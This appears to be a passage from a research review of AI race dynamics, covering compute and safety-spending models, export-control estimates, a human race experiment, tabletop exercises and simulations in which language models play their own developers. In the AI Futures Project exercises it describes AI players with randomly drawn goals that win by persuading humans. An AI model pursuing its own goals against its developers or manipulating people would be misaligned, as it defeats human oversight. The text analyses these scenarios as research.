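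If compute gets cheaper and a developer doubles both kinds of spending, safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, as in one of the paper's examples, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by 19 percent if θ is 0.5 and fall by 29 percent if θ is 2. Among identical developers, more expensive compute therefore makes a race safer only when θ exceeds α/β. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that safety measures can scale well with larger models, but nobody knows whether θ would stay low for systems far more capable than today's.

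A subsidy for one developer has a less predictable effect. If it is large enough, rivals can't compete, and the favoured developer can spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy may only intensify the race. Subsidising the more careful developer isn't always best either. If that developer is more careful because it fears a disaster more, the subsidy can push its rival into cutting corners to keep up, which may increase the overall danger. If it is more careful because it thinks safety is hard to achieve, the subsidy reliably helps only when the rival thinks safety is trivially easy and the danger comes from the winner alone. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving many numerical cases but did not prove them.

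These subsidies make all compute cheaper and leave the developer to decide how much goes to safety. A government could instead require more safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies whether the compute for it should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the pace of capability progress unchanged, which matters if a foreign rival is close behind. In the baseline, giving up 11.5 percent of the value of the services the company would deliver to customers during the takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. But in this model the company does not buy chips with customers' payments. If it did, the same policy would leave it with less compute later.

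Export controls raise the price of compute for one side only. In Jensen and colleagues' examples, a higher price for one developer can make the race safer if θ is not too low. But they do not study export controls, and developers in their model cannot respond to a high price by making their own chips.

### Scenarios in which compute decides the outcome

*Why America Wins*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, defends a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15 percent. The essay argues that the lag is short despite this fivefold advantage because the compute available to a single project matters more than the national total. In the scenario, China concentrates two thirds of its chips in one national project, which gives that project 10 percent of the world's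 compute. The leading American company has 15 to 20 percent, or 1.5 to 2 times as much.

The essay also considers whether Chinese talent could make up the difference. In the AI Futures Project's model, multiplying the number of top researchers by 1,000 speeds up progress only 25 times, because they share the same compute. The essay concludes that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would have little effect. But if returns diminish at a constant rate over that range, twice the talent would still speed up progress 1.4 times, and four times the talent 1.9 times. Those gains are significant compared with a compute lead of 1.5 to 2 times. The essay's better argument is that America recruits from the whole world and China may have no talent advantage at all.

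The conclusion depends on when the decisive period comes. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if America enforces its controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them well. According to the essay, China will be in a strong position if the decisive period comes in the 2030s instead of 2027 or 2028. The International Center for Law & Economics describes a wider debate that is also split over timing, with supporters of controls expecting very powerful AI soon and critics thinking it may take a decade or more.

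Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents two futures. In one, the United States enforces tighter chip controls and stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute compounds, because a company with more compute can run more experiments and so find more algorithmic improvements. The paper also describes a feedback loop in which a large lead attracts allies, who provide markets and support for American rules, which strengthens the lead.

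Anthropic sells models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, so it would benefit commercially from restrictions on its rivals and from government help in selling American AI abroad. The two futures also differ in several policies at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of chips. Anthropic says Chinese models are close to American ones partly because of smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation. If distillation is a large part of the reason, the American lead depends on stopping copying as well as on owning chips. This fits Gan's finding that slower diffusion delays a follower more than slower compute growth does.

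Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* objects that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while US export controls were getting stricter. This is evidence against a simple link between chips and capability, but it doesn't show that the controls failed, because the gap might have shrunk sooner without them.

### Counting the chips in an export ban

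*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the American think tank Institute for Progress, comes closest to a numerical model of export controls. It adds up the AI chips that each country would obtain from 2026 production under nine export scenarios, which vary how much China buys. China's total consists of its own output, smuggled chips and any legal imports, with older chips weighted by their lower performance.

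Without exports or smuggling, the United States obtains 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China, depending on whether developers can use fast, low-precision arithmetic that only the newest chips support. Unlimited sales of Nvidia's H200, an older chip, would cut that advantage to between about 1.2 and 6.7 times. In an earlier run for a more advanced chip, the B30A, the Institute for Progress found that the US advantage would fall from 31 times to less than 4, and that China could obtain slightly more compute than the United States if other American chipmakers sold comparable products.

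The ratio is so sensitive because China starts with so little. If America obtains 100 units and China 4.8, the ratio is 21. Selling China 10 more units lowers it to 6.8. If factories have to make 10 fewer units for America in order to supply those 10 to China, the ratio falls to 6.1.

These ratios cover only one year's chips, and the countries' installed totals are less lopsided. The ratios also assume that sales to China add to its own production. The Institute for Progress argues that Chinese factories can't meet demand and that Beijing will support them whatever Washington does. In the legal analysis *Strategic Stalemates*, Liu and Lee (2026) contend that controls often have the unintended effect of boosting Chinese self-reliance and research. Both claims can be true if controls reduce China's compute for several years but increase its production later, though a single year's count can't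 show that increase.

The controls may also weaken American companies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) expects a national lead in compute to compound as AI companies reinvest their revenue. By the same reasoning, chipmakers that can't sell to China have less revenue to reinvest. Lawfare cites Federal Reserve research linking the controls to a fall of more than $150 billion in the market value of American companies, and argues that companies with smaller markets invest less in research. The effect depends on whether buyers elsewhere would take the same chips. When supply is short, as in some of the Institute for Progress's scenarios, a lost Chinese sale may cost the chipmaker very little.

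### Leverage over third countries

Control over supply can also give a state influence over countries other than its rival. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's 1945 idea that a large state can direct trade towards smaller partners until they depend on it, then use that dependence for political ends. This influence comes from asymmetry in the relationship. If a small country gets 60 percent of its compute from a supplier that earns 1 percent of its revenue there, a cut-off would hurt the country far more than the supplier. China can use the same mechanism where it dominates supply, and Liu and Lee note that it responded to American chip controls by restricting exports of critical minerals.

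American policy on AI models already treats friends differently from others. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a licence requirement that restricted one company's most specialised model to approved American institutions until a letter of 26 June exempted certain trusted partners.

*GPS-Bench* (2026) simulates how other countries might respond to chip controls. Software agents represent governments, chipmakers and AI laboratories, and can commit to joint projects. They formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese members. Agents for third countries, such as Japan, South Korea and India, joined the Western bloc. When the rules required every agent to include a partner from the rival side, 37 of 72 coalitions had members from both sides. Their deals covered older chips and inspections, but none covered the most advanced chips. These deals show what the agents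 could agree on when they had to work together, but they are poor evidence that governments would choose to do so.

### Ageing chips, electricity and free models

None of these models accounts for the retirement of old chips. The Institute for Progress finds that developers have used each generation for frontier training for about four years, and expects that period to shorten as Nvidia releases new designs more often. If a country's compute doubles every six months, chips bought four years ago make up less than 1 percent of its total, so their retirement hardly matters. But if a country's supply stops and its chips are evenly spread across four years of purchases, it loses a quarter of its original stock of frontier training chips every year. The effect of export controls could therefore grow without any change in policy. Qian and Liu's model omits this effect because it holds the capital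 stock constant, as does the AI Futures Project's because it holds national shares constant.

Electricity appears in Clancy and Naugle's diagram but in none of the calculations. A country's usable compute is limited by its chips or its power supply, whichever can support less. If American data centres had 10 gigawatts' worth of chips but only 6 gigawatts of power, 40 percent of the chips would stand idle, and the Institute for Progress's ratios would overstate the American advantage. More power would help China little if it lacked chips. The AI Futures Project expects America to find enough electricity until 2028 but concedes that China's energy advantage would matter more in the 2030s. Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda (2025), in *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, expect the location of power supplies to influence where companies develop AI and who owns it. They warn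 that China and the Gulf states can direct resources to energy for AI even against market forces.

The country with more compute does not necessarily gain more influence either. Lawfare reports that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba releases for anyone to download. The Austrian institute oiip sees open models as the main way for second-tier states to keep access to nearly the best AI. Anthropic, however, says that businesses still use Chinese open models less than closed frontier ones, and that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models to themselves.

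An open model can also give its maker influence over the tools developers learn and the standards they adopt. This differs from the influence Hirschman described because the maker can't take back downloaded copies. A government that adopts Qwen may become friendlier to Chinese technology without depending on China for access. If it runs the model on American chips, Washington may still have more power than Beijing to cut it off.

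## Races played by people: experiments and tabletop exercises

Most of the models so far assume that each player chooses the option with the highest expected payoff. Real people may choose differently, and researchers can find out how by having them play. In laboratory experiments, many people make the same few choices for small sums of money, while in tabletop exercises a handful of players negotiate, lie and attack each other for hours.

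### A race with a private risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a race for technological supremacy. In every round, both players choose at the same time between safe development, which moves a company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. They then see each other's choice, progress, earnings and risk. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

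In each round, two companies that both choose the safe option get 1 point each, and two that both choose the unsafe option get 2 each. If their choices differ, the unsafe company gets 2.4 points and the safe one gets 0.6. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a much larger prize of 100 points (worth £2), which the players split if they tie.

The more often a player moves unsafely, the higher their risk of a setback that wipes out everything they have earned in the race. The risk equals the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a player who makes six unsafe moves out of nine has a 40 percent chance of a setback. But setbacks happen only to players who win or tie, so losers keep their small earnings no matter how many unsafe moves they made.

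The table gives the average number of points for a player in a nine-round race, from the paper's formulas:

| Choices in every round | Maximum risk 10 percent | Maximum risk 60 percent | Maximum risk 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With a maximum of 10 percent, each player does better by racing whatever the rival does, and both prefer mutual racing to mutual safety, which is the deadlock described earlier. At 60 or 90 percent, a player does better by matching the rival, so the game is a trust dilemma. It would be a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum were between about 13 and 51 percent, a range the experiment did not include.

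That comparison covers only players who never switch between safe and unsafe moves. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe move is enough to win. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90 percent, playing unsafe in one of nine rounds carries only a 10 percent risk and earns about 99 points on average, so it is never an equilibrium for both players to always play safe. Against a rival who always plays unsafe, a player can score more by deliberately losing than by tying. A player who starts safe and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind and keeps about 17 points, while one who ties by playing unsafe throughout averages 7.

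In most of the models in earlier sections, a disaster harms both sides, so coming second does not protect a player as it does in this experiment. The experiment therefore tests how people handle a risk to themselves, but not whether they would hold back to avoid a catastrophe that a rival might cause anyway.

### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and based their main analysis on 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Before collecting data, the researchers registered two predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a player's taste for gambling, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe moves.

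Contrary to both predictions, the average player chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk from the second round on, and people who preferred riskier gambles did not play the race more recklessly.

The researchers then added a version with a maximum risk of 10 percent, in which the average player chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time. This rate differed from that of each other group by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. But this group played later than the others, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent risk group and 43 percent in the 90 percent risk group. In regressions that adjust for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between risk levels are not statistically significant.

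Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for patterns in the sequence of moves. The clearest was that people tended to copy a reckless rival. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. People who started with an unsafe move also tended to play less safely later.

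Some of the apparent copying may come from differences between pairs. If some pairs are more reckless than others, each player's unsafe moves will tend to follow the other's even if neither is responding to the other. The paper also reports the type of regression the researchers had registered, which gives each pair its own general level of recklessness. In that regression, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high, and the effect is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

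The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose safety, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by 26 percent in one analysis (p = 0.048). In a second analysis, which leaves out each player's opening move, the reduction was 21 percent and not statistically significant (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen unsafe development, being ahead slightly increased the estimated odds of choosing it again. A simpler analysis, which assumes that being ahead has the same effect in every situation, finds no sign that players who were behind took more risks.

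Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show how much risk people would have taken without one. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this and warn against reading the patterns in the order of play as cause and effect. Unlike governments, the players could not talk, sign an agreement or stop developing, and they had only £2 at stake.

### Players who imitate success

The rules of the experiment come from a series of models that began with *To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and three colleagues. In these models, two companies split a benefit of 4 points each round in proportion to their speed, and a safe company gives up 1 point. If an unsafe company moves at a speed of 1.5 and its safe rival moves at 1, the unsafe company gets 1.5/2.5 of the benefit, or 2.4 points. The safe company gets 1.6 and keeps 0.6 after giving up 1.

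In these evolutionary models, players imitate one another instead of calculating their best reply. Each keeps a fixed strategy, but from time to time it compares its average payoff with another player's and may switch to that player's strategy. If the other strategy earns d points more, the probability of switching is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β measures how strongly payoffs influence imitation. Players also occasionally pick a strategy at random, so no strategy disappears for good.

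Later papers in the series studied rewards and penalties, voluntary safety commitments and differences between developers. Fernández Domingos and Han say the earlier models often left out players who respond to a rival's moves. Their version has four strategies: always play safe, always play unsafe, start safe and then copy the rival's last move, or start unsafe and then copy the rival's last move.

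When payoffs matter a great deal (β = 2), the strategy that takes over depends on the maximum risk:

| Maximum risk | Dominant strategy |
|---|---|
| Below 20 percent | Always unsafe |
| 20 to 60 percent | Start unsafe, then copy the rival |
| Above 60 percent | Start safe, then copy the rival |

In the last of these cases, unsafe development almost disappears because players who all start safe have no unsafe behavior to copy. But the people in the experiment still chose unsafe development more than half the time when the maximum was 90 percent.

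To match the players' behaviour, Fernández Domingos and Han had to set β at 0.01 and make random choices more common. At that value, a player who meets a strategy worth 10 points more has only about a 52 percent chance of adopting it. This slight preference adds up over many comparisons, but the model fits the data by assuming that payoffs influence people's choices very weakly. The researchers also chose the four strategies after seeing how people played, so the fit isn't an independent test of the theory.

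*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses Han's payoff rule to have language models play the race in groups of up to five. The companies split a benefit of 4 points a round, however many of them there are. Five safe companies would each receive 0.8 points, minus 1 for safety, and so lose 0.2 a round, while five unsafe companies would each earn 0.8. Adding competitors thus makes safety unprofitable, so an increase in unsafe play could come from either the extra competition or the lower payoff for safety.

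### Intelligence Rising

The best-documented tabletop exercise on an AI race is Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Cambridge, Oxford and the United States began developing in the late 2010s. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators observed in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. A typical game had 8 to 12 players. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* reports that a game takes four to five hours and that attempts to make it much shorter failed.

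Four teams usually play, two as the American and Chinese governments and two as technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which can range from a treaty proposal to a blockade, and divides its research capacity among AI projects. Teams commit to their choices before seeing the others', and they can keep some moves secret. The facilitator then decides the results, often with dice.

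Each team has a budget and three kinds of power: soft power (persuasion and reputation), hard power (military force) and cyber power. Influence is therefore split into several scores, unlike the single share of control in Gan's model. Compute was originally part of a general measure of research capacity, along with researchers and data, but it became so important in play that the designers added a separate rule for it at a participant's request.

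Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which earlier advances each new one depends on. The tree has two branches, one for language and understanding the world and one for systems that learn by acting in complex environments. The top of the tree is what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Advances along the way create problems such as disinformation or unemployment, which lower a global stability score unless the players deal with them.

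When a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll determines whether it is safe. Several teams often reach this point on the final turn, and each rolls separately. One unsafe system spoils the outcome for everyone. If each system had an 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all were safe would be 64 percent with two systems and 51 percent with three. As in step 3 of the earlier worked example, each extra racer increases the risk.

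### Blocs, theft and broken agreements

Players usually split into national blocs. The Chinese government and its company often sat together and planned as one team without being told to. American companies also sided with their government, but often wanted favourable regulation or other benefits in return. They also acted without their government's knowledge more often than Chinese companies did. Companies stressed safety in public but often put it off until the end in their own research.

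Stealing AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI while the other led in cyber power, so a theft could erase the AI lead in a single turn. Gan's model, in which diffusion closes the gap gradually, would badly understate such a sudden loss.

The players rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology together. When they did, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that military conflict never improved the outcome. In their experience, secret cyber capabilities could be more destabilising than a military build-up, perhaps because rivals can see the build-up.

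In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to delay for safety reasons, and no team took it. If the offer was made in about 40 unrelated games, this result would suggest that fewer than 7 percent of similar teams would delay. It can't be used to predict what a government facing different choices would do. Some players agreed to pause earlier, before the most advanced AI was within reach, and their games tended to end better.

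Compute also caused conflict. In around a third of the most recent games, it was the main factor in China's actions towards Taiwan, and China used military force to seize the factories of the chipmaker TSMC. American companies then lost ground because they could get chips only from factories elsewhere. In some games, China also restarted production there and gained compute of its own. The loss of the factories slowed AI development but didn't stop it, and rarely decided the game.

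Running these games also led the facilitators to accept that China might "win" if an agreement guaranteed that other states would keep their autonomy. Without such a guarantee, in their view, the side about to lose could see the winner's AI as a threat to its existence and attack. Such a guarantee resembles the smaller advantage for the winner in Roussel and colleagues' model and Tan's proposal to share the prize. The agreement would be hard to enforce, however, because whoever had the most powerful AI might break it.

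In one game that its players later described in detail, the United States, China and the two companies agreed after six game years of diplomacy to stop most research into more capable AI. But China had been secretly building up cyber power and was close to winning, which a team could do by staying three points ahead of the others in any one kind of power for a round. The American players agreed to ignore a breach of the deal by Alphabet so that it could develop cyberweapons. Alphabet tried to build AGI instead. China attacked the company's headquarters, the United States retaliated with nuclear weapons, and China eventually deployed a safe system and imposed its rule on the world.

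The game illustrates how a company could wreck an agreement between governments, which a two-country model cannot represent. But it might have gone differently if the roles had been assigned differently or the rules explained more clearly. Alphabet's player had wanted to do the research in secret and announced it openly because he had not understood how secret moves worked. China's player had asked for the role because he expected the others to cooperate and wanted to teach them to be careful with ruthless opponents.

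### How the rules shape the result

Gruetzemacher and colleagues are open about the limits of their evidence. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided what happened in it and wrote about the patterns they saw. They had completed forms for only 17 of the 43 games. For the paper, each facilitator wrote down observations separately, and the three then grouped them in a session led by a co-author who had not run any of the games. But they had exchanged lessons for years, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The paper also describes how common most of the patterns were with words such as "often" or "quite a few" rather than counts.

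Some of the findings follow closely from the rules:

| What the facilitators reported | A rule or design choice that helps to produce it |
|---|---|
| Companies advance faster than governments can regulate them | The designers made companies race ahead unless governments act early |
| China nationalises its companies more easily | An American attempt has to pass extra checks for political or legal opposition |
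| American elections disrupt long-term plans | A dice roll decides an election every second turn |
| Progress is fast and hard to absorb | The designers set a faster pace than they expected in reality |
| Teams rush towards the most advanced AI | Safely deploying it is a way to win |

These choices may be realistic. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the deliberately fast pace turned out closer to reality than they had expected. But in each case the evidence is whatever justified the rule, and seeing the result 43 times adds little to it.

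The rules about winning matter most. If only one team can win, the game doesn't reward restraint, and people playing in their free time may want an exciting contest. One of the American players in the game described above said he compromised on his wish to cooperate partly because he did not want to spoil a competitive game. He wanted a version in which everyone could win together. A fair test of whether people prefer joint restraint would need to let them score it above a risky victory, as the payoffs in a trust dilemma do.

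The rules did not dictate all of the players' choices. Nobody told the Chinese teams to act as one or made players break agreements, and the teams could have accepted the facilitator's offer to delay deployment. These choices are more informative about how people play, though the victory conditions still influenced them.

The results also depend on who played. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. At least 39 included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so. All five conference games were at effective altruism events, and many people in that community worry about AI risk. These backgrounds might make the players more cautious than real officials, so it is striking that they still raced. They also mean the players came with similar ideas about what an AI race looks like.

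The portrayal of China is especially uncertain. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the Chinese teams generally acted more consistently than the American ones and took safety at least as seriously. But the players were mostly Western, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. The result shows what they believed about China, or how they liked to play it, and is weak evidence of how Beijing would act. The rules also reward China for reaching the most advanced AI, which may not be Beijing's goal if Chan is right.

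### When would a rival attack?

Intelligence Rising covers a whole race, including attacks, while RAND's Breakwater concentrates on the attacks. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) examines when the United States or China might use cyberattacks, military force or other means beyond normal peacetime statecraft to slow the other's progress towards AGI. Either country might do so to protect its lead or to stop its rival from getting there first.

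The researchers also want to know how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks players will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. These questions address a gap in the theory of deterrence by sabotage. A game can show whether players argue about China's fear of an American project or the damage retaliation would do, and what sort of news changes their minds, but it cannot measure how great that fear or damage would be.

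A player who thinks AGI is six months away may see the present as the last chance to act, while one who thinks it is ten years away can wait for better intelligence or try to negotiate. Breakwater could test this by giving similar teams different forecasts and keeping everything else the same. If the teams with the shorter forecast attacked more often, that would support the worry that talk of an imminent breakthrough is itself destabilising.

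RAND presents the results of the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. This caution is appropriate because a few games can show that a path to conflict is conceivable, but not how likely governments are to take it. RAND started the project itself and paid for it with gifts and its own income, so no government client set the questions.

### Changing which government is worried

The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, also runs tabletop exercises. One player acts as the AI systems and draws their goals at random, so the goals may not match what the developers intended. Other players act as governments, AI companies and people who work on AI safety. A participant's account of two of the games describes what happened when different governments were worried about AI.

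In one game, which resembled Plan A, the American government was highly competent and very worried about losing control of AI. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other game, China had these qualities and regarded an AI takeover and American dominance as equally unacceptable. The remaining players behaved roughly as they expected the real actors to, and the AI systems won easily.

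The participant attributes the difference to what each government could offer. When the United States proposed a pause, it could otherwise have kept racing and probably won, so China had reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. Whether China would refuse to stay in second place, as Salib predicts, may therefore depend on how bad its alternative looks. When China proposed the pause, it had little to offer that a determined leader wanted. Even Brazil, an economic partner, would not support the proposal because it feared opposing the United States.

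The comparison rests on one game of each kind, and different players or a different draw of the AI's goals might have changed either ending. The scenario with the worried Chinese government began about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy, and another participant thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal.

The game with the worried Chinese government also showed that the location of new chip production can suddenly become more important. At one point, conventional missiles destroyed data centres holding much of the world's compute. Taiwan's factories had not changed, but their monthly output was now larger relative to the compute that remained. If the world has 100 units of compute and Taiwan adds 5 a month, a month's production increases the total by 5 percent. If an attack destroys 70 of those units, the same production increases the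 total by 17 percent. A government that attacked data centres could therefore start a second crisis over Taiwan.

That is a gap in the calculated models, most of which treat compute as something that only grows. The game is much weaker evidence that such an attack would succeed, because a facilitator's decision that conventional missiles work cannot settle the dispute over whether sabotage would require nuclear weapons. The game also cannot show how persuasive AI will be. Its AI systems gained influence over humans mainly by persuading them, and the participant who described it doubted that real systems would be as persuasive.

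### What tabletop exercises are useful for

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching tool. It is meant partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and Gruetzemacher told Axios he would like members of the Trump administration to play it and see the need for coordination. An exercise can teach these lessons well without predicting anything. An official who has seen an agreement collapse over a vague clause in a game, or lost a lead to theft, may ask better questions about the next real agreement.

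The facilitators say that players often arrive confident about how AI will develop and leave less certain, an impression they formed by talking to people during and after the games. Testing whether the change lasts would require surveys before and after play, preferably with a comparison group. A game could also do harm if it convinces officials that a race is inevitable, because each side might then prepare for the other to race.

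Exercises help researchers find things a model has left out. A company that deceives its own government, an election that ends a treaty or an attack on chip factories can come up in an afternoon of play. Researchers can then add it to a model and calculate how much it matters. Exercises can also test plans for agreements. For example, one team could try to break Plan A's scheme for mutually assured compute destruction. Any weakness it found that the designers had missed would be worth knowing about, even if no real government had the same idea.

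Finding out what causes racing takes a different design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a classification by the wargaming researcher E. M. Bartels that includes "alternative conditions" games, which compare decisions in different circumstances. For an AI race, organisers could randomly assign similar groups to play with or without inspections. People who did not know the study's purpose could decide the results of moves and record what happened. Chinese and American officials or experts could play their own countries, and a separate team could run the game under its own rules.

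It is hard to run enough games with people to measure the effect of a policy such as inspections. If inspections reduced the share of games that end in a race from 60 to 40 percent, researchers would need about 100 games with inspections and 100 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At four and a half hours a game, that is roughly 900 hours of play, compared with almost 200 hours for all 43 games of Intelligence Rising. Language models can play the same number of games far more cheaply.

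## Races played by language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, make it practical to run large numbers of games, and they also write out reasons for their moves. But an experiment with four language models has only four kinds of player, no matter how many games it includes, and none of those players is a government or a company.

### Four models playing their own makers

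In May 2026, two developers released an open-source simulation in which language models play the companies that built them. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek-Chat plays the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models compete for compute, capital and influence in turns that each represent a year. The United States and China appear as parent states, but no model plays them. Fixed rules, scheduled events and a jury determine what happens to them.

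Each company has three resources:

- Compute, in units equivalent to one Nvidia H200 chip, covers both chips and electricity. The designers expect electricity to be the bottleneck in the United States and chips in China.
- Capital, from 0 to 100, is money to spend. It comes from customers and investments.
- Influence, from 0 to 100, is social and political standing. A company uses it to shape narratives, lobby institutions and weaken competitors.

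The two countries together can never have more than 5,000 units of compute, while in reality OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 could power more than a million such units. The United States can devote at most half of its compute to AI, and China at most 80 percent.

The national caps matter because three companies share the American compute and only one uses China's. In an invented example, the United States has 3,000 units of compute and China has 600. The American companies can use 1,500 units, or 500 each, and DeepSeek can use 480. The United States has five times as much compute as China, but each American company can use only slightly more than DeepSeek. The AI Futures Project's scenario also narrows the gap by concentrating China's chips in one project, but China chooses to do that, whereas this simulation simply includes only one Chinese company.

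Each country also has a number for supply-chain robustness, which affects the price of compute, and one for infrastructure build-out, which sets how much compute it can add each year. Countries and companies have positions on four value scales, which cover how far ahead they plan, how transparent they are, how much risk they accept and how democratic they are. A position can move by at most 5 points a year, and a company's positions stay tied to its country's. The designers asked language models for the starting positions and adjusted some by hand.

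Each year, a company can take up to two of seven actions:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Acquire compute | Buys compute from the national pool |
| Accelerate infrastructure | Increases the compute its country adds each year |
| Invest capital | Earns a 10 percent return the next year |
| Build influence | Raises its own influence |
| Publish a narrative | Moves its own or another actor's position on a value scale by up to 5 points |
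| Diminish a competitor | Lowers a rival's influence |
| Lobby an institution | Moves its country's values towards its own |

A turn has six phases:

1. National compute grows, and any scheduled event takes place.
2. Each company writes out its reasoning and proposes actions without seeing the others' proposals.
3. A jury checks the proposals against the rules. A company may revise its proposal twice before it loses its turn.
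4. The program carries out the actions and pays each company its income from customers. If companies request more compute than their country has available, the program scales down their requests in proportion.
5. A second jury scores the state of the world and the conduct of each company.
6. A third jury updates the two countries' values, and the program calculates the companies' scores.

The companies can also send one another short messages, up to 500 tokens (a few hundred words) a turn.

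All three juries consist of a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model. The Jury of Alignment acts as a referee in phase 3. In phase 5, the Grand Jury gives the world a Universal Prosperity Score and each company an Alignment Score, both from 0 to 100. The MacroJury sets national values in phase 6 by taking the median of its members' answers. The designers found that older models made arithmetic mistakes when enforcing resource limits, and that newer models fixed the problem.

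A company's overall score is a weighted combination of its Alignment Score and a second score that the program calculates by formula. The designers compare each company with its own starting point and call a result a dominant win if the top score is at least twice the runner-up's.

### How a lead feeds itself

This simulation includes the loop from revenue to compute, which most of the models in earlier sections lack. A company's income from customers depends on its influence multiplied by its compute.

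The example below uses invented numbers. Income is influence times compute, divided by 1,000. Each company spends all its income on compute, and one unit of capital buys 10 units of compute. The leader has an influence of 60 and the follower 40.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at the start | 200 | 100 |
| Income in year 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Compute after year 1 | 320 | 140 |
| Income in year 2 | 19.2 | 5.6 |
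| Compute after year 2 | 512 | 196 |

The leader starts with twice the follower's compute and ends with 2.6 times as much. The gap grows because the leader's higher influence makes its compute grow by 60 percent a year, compared with 40 percent for the follower. If both companies had an influence of 50, both would grow by 50 percent a year and the leader would keep twice the follower's compute. Under this rule, a follower could stop the lead from widening by bringing the leader's influence down to 40, without buying extra chips.

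The caps can also stop the loop, because once the American companies together request more compute than their country has available, extra income no longer buys them all they want.

### What the test runs found

The designers ran dozens of three-year games under four scenarios. One had no shocks. In each of the other three, either governments took more control of AI companies and their compute, tariffs disrupted the hardware supply, or researchers made a breakthrough in understanding how AI models work. Companies concentrated on gathering resources after governments took more control, and became more transparent after the breakthrough.

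Games in which the companies used the message channel had higher prosperity scores. This does not show that talking raised the scores, because the channel was always open and the companies chose whether to use it. Companies that were already inclined to cooperate may have talked more. The juries might also have given higher scores because they liked what they read in the messages.

The weights in the overall score had a large effect on how the companies played. They bought compute and invested when the formula counted for more, but communicated more honestly and held back in the compute race when the Alignment Score did. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company that hoards compute gets 80 on the formula and 40 for alignment, while a restrained company gets 50 and 70. The hoarding company wins by 68 to 56 if the formula counts for 70 percent of the total, but loses by 52 to 64 if it counts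 for 30 percent. The designers' choice of weights therefore partly determined whether the companies raced.

Claude improved most from its starting point, but no company achieved a dominant win. DeepSeek became more transparent and democratic than its starting values suggested, which surprised the designers. They speculate that the rules may encourage good behaviour, or that China may benefit if American companies slow down to work on safety. Having Claude play DeepSeek and DeepSeek-Chat play Anthropic would show whether the behaviour comes from the role or the language model.

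These observations are weak evidence about a real race. The designers call the simulation a proof of concept and report no statistics. In three years, a value can move by at most 15 points, which leaves little time for a lasting arrangement to form or break down. Claude, GPT and Gemini also judge games in which they compete, while DeepSeek's model is not on any jury. Claude's strong result might partly reflect the jurors' preferences.

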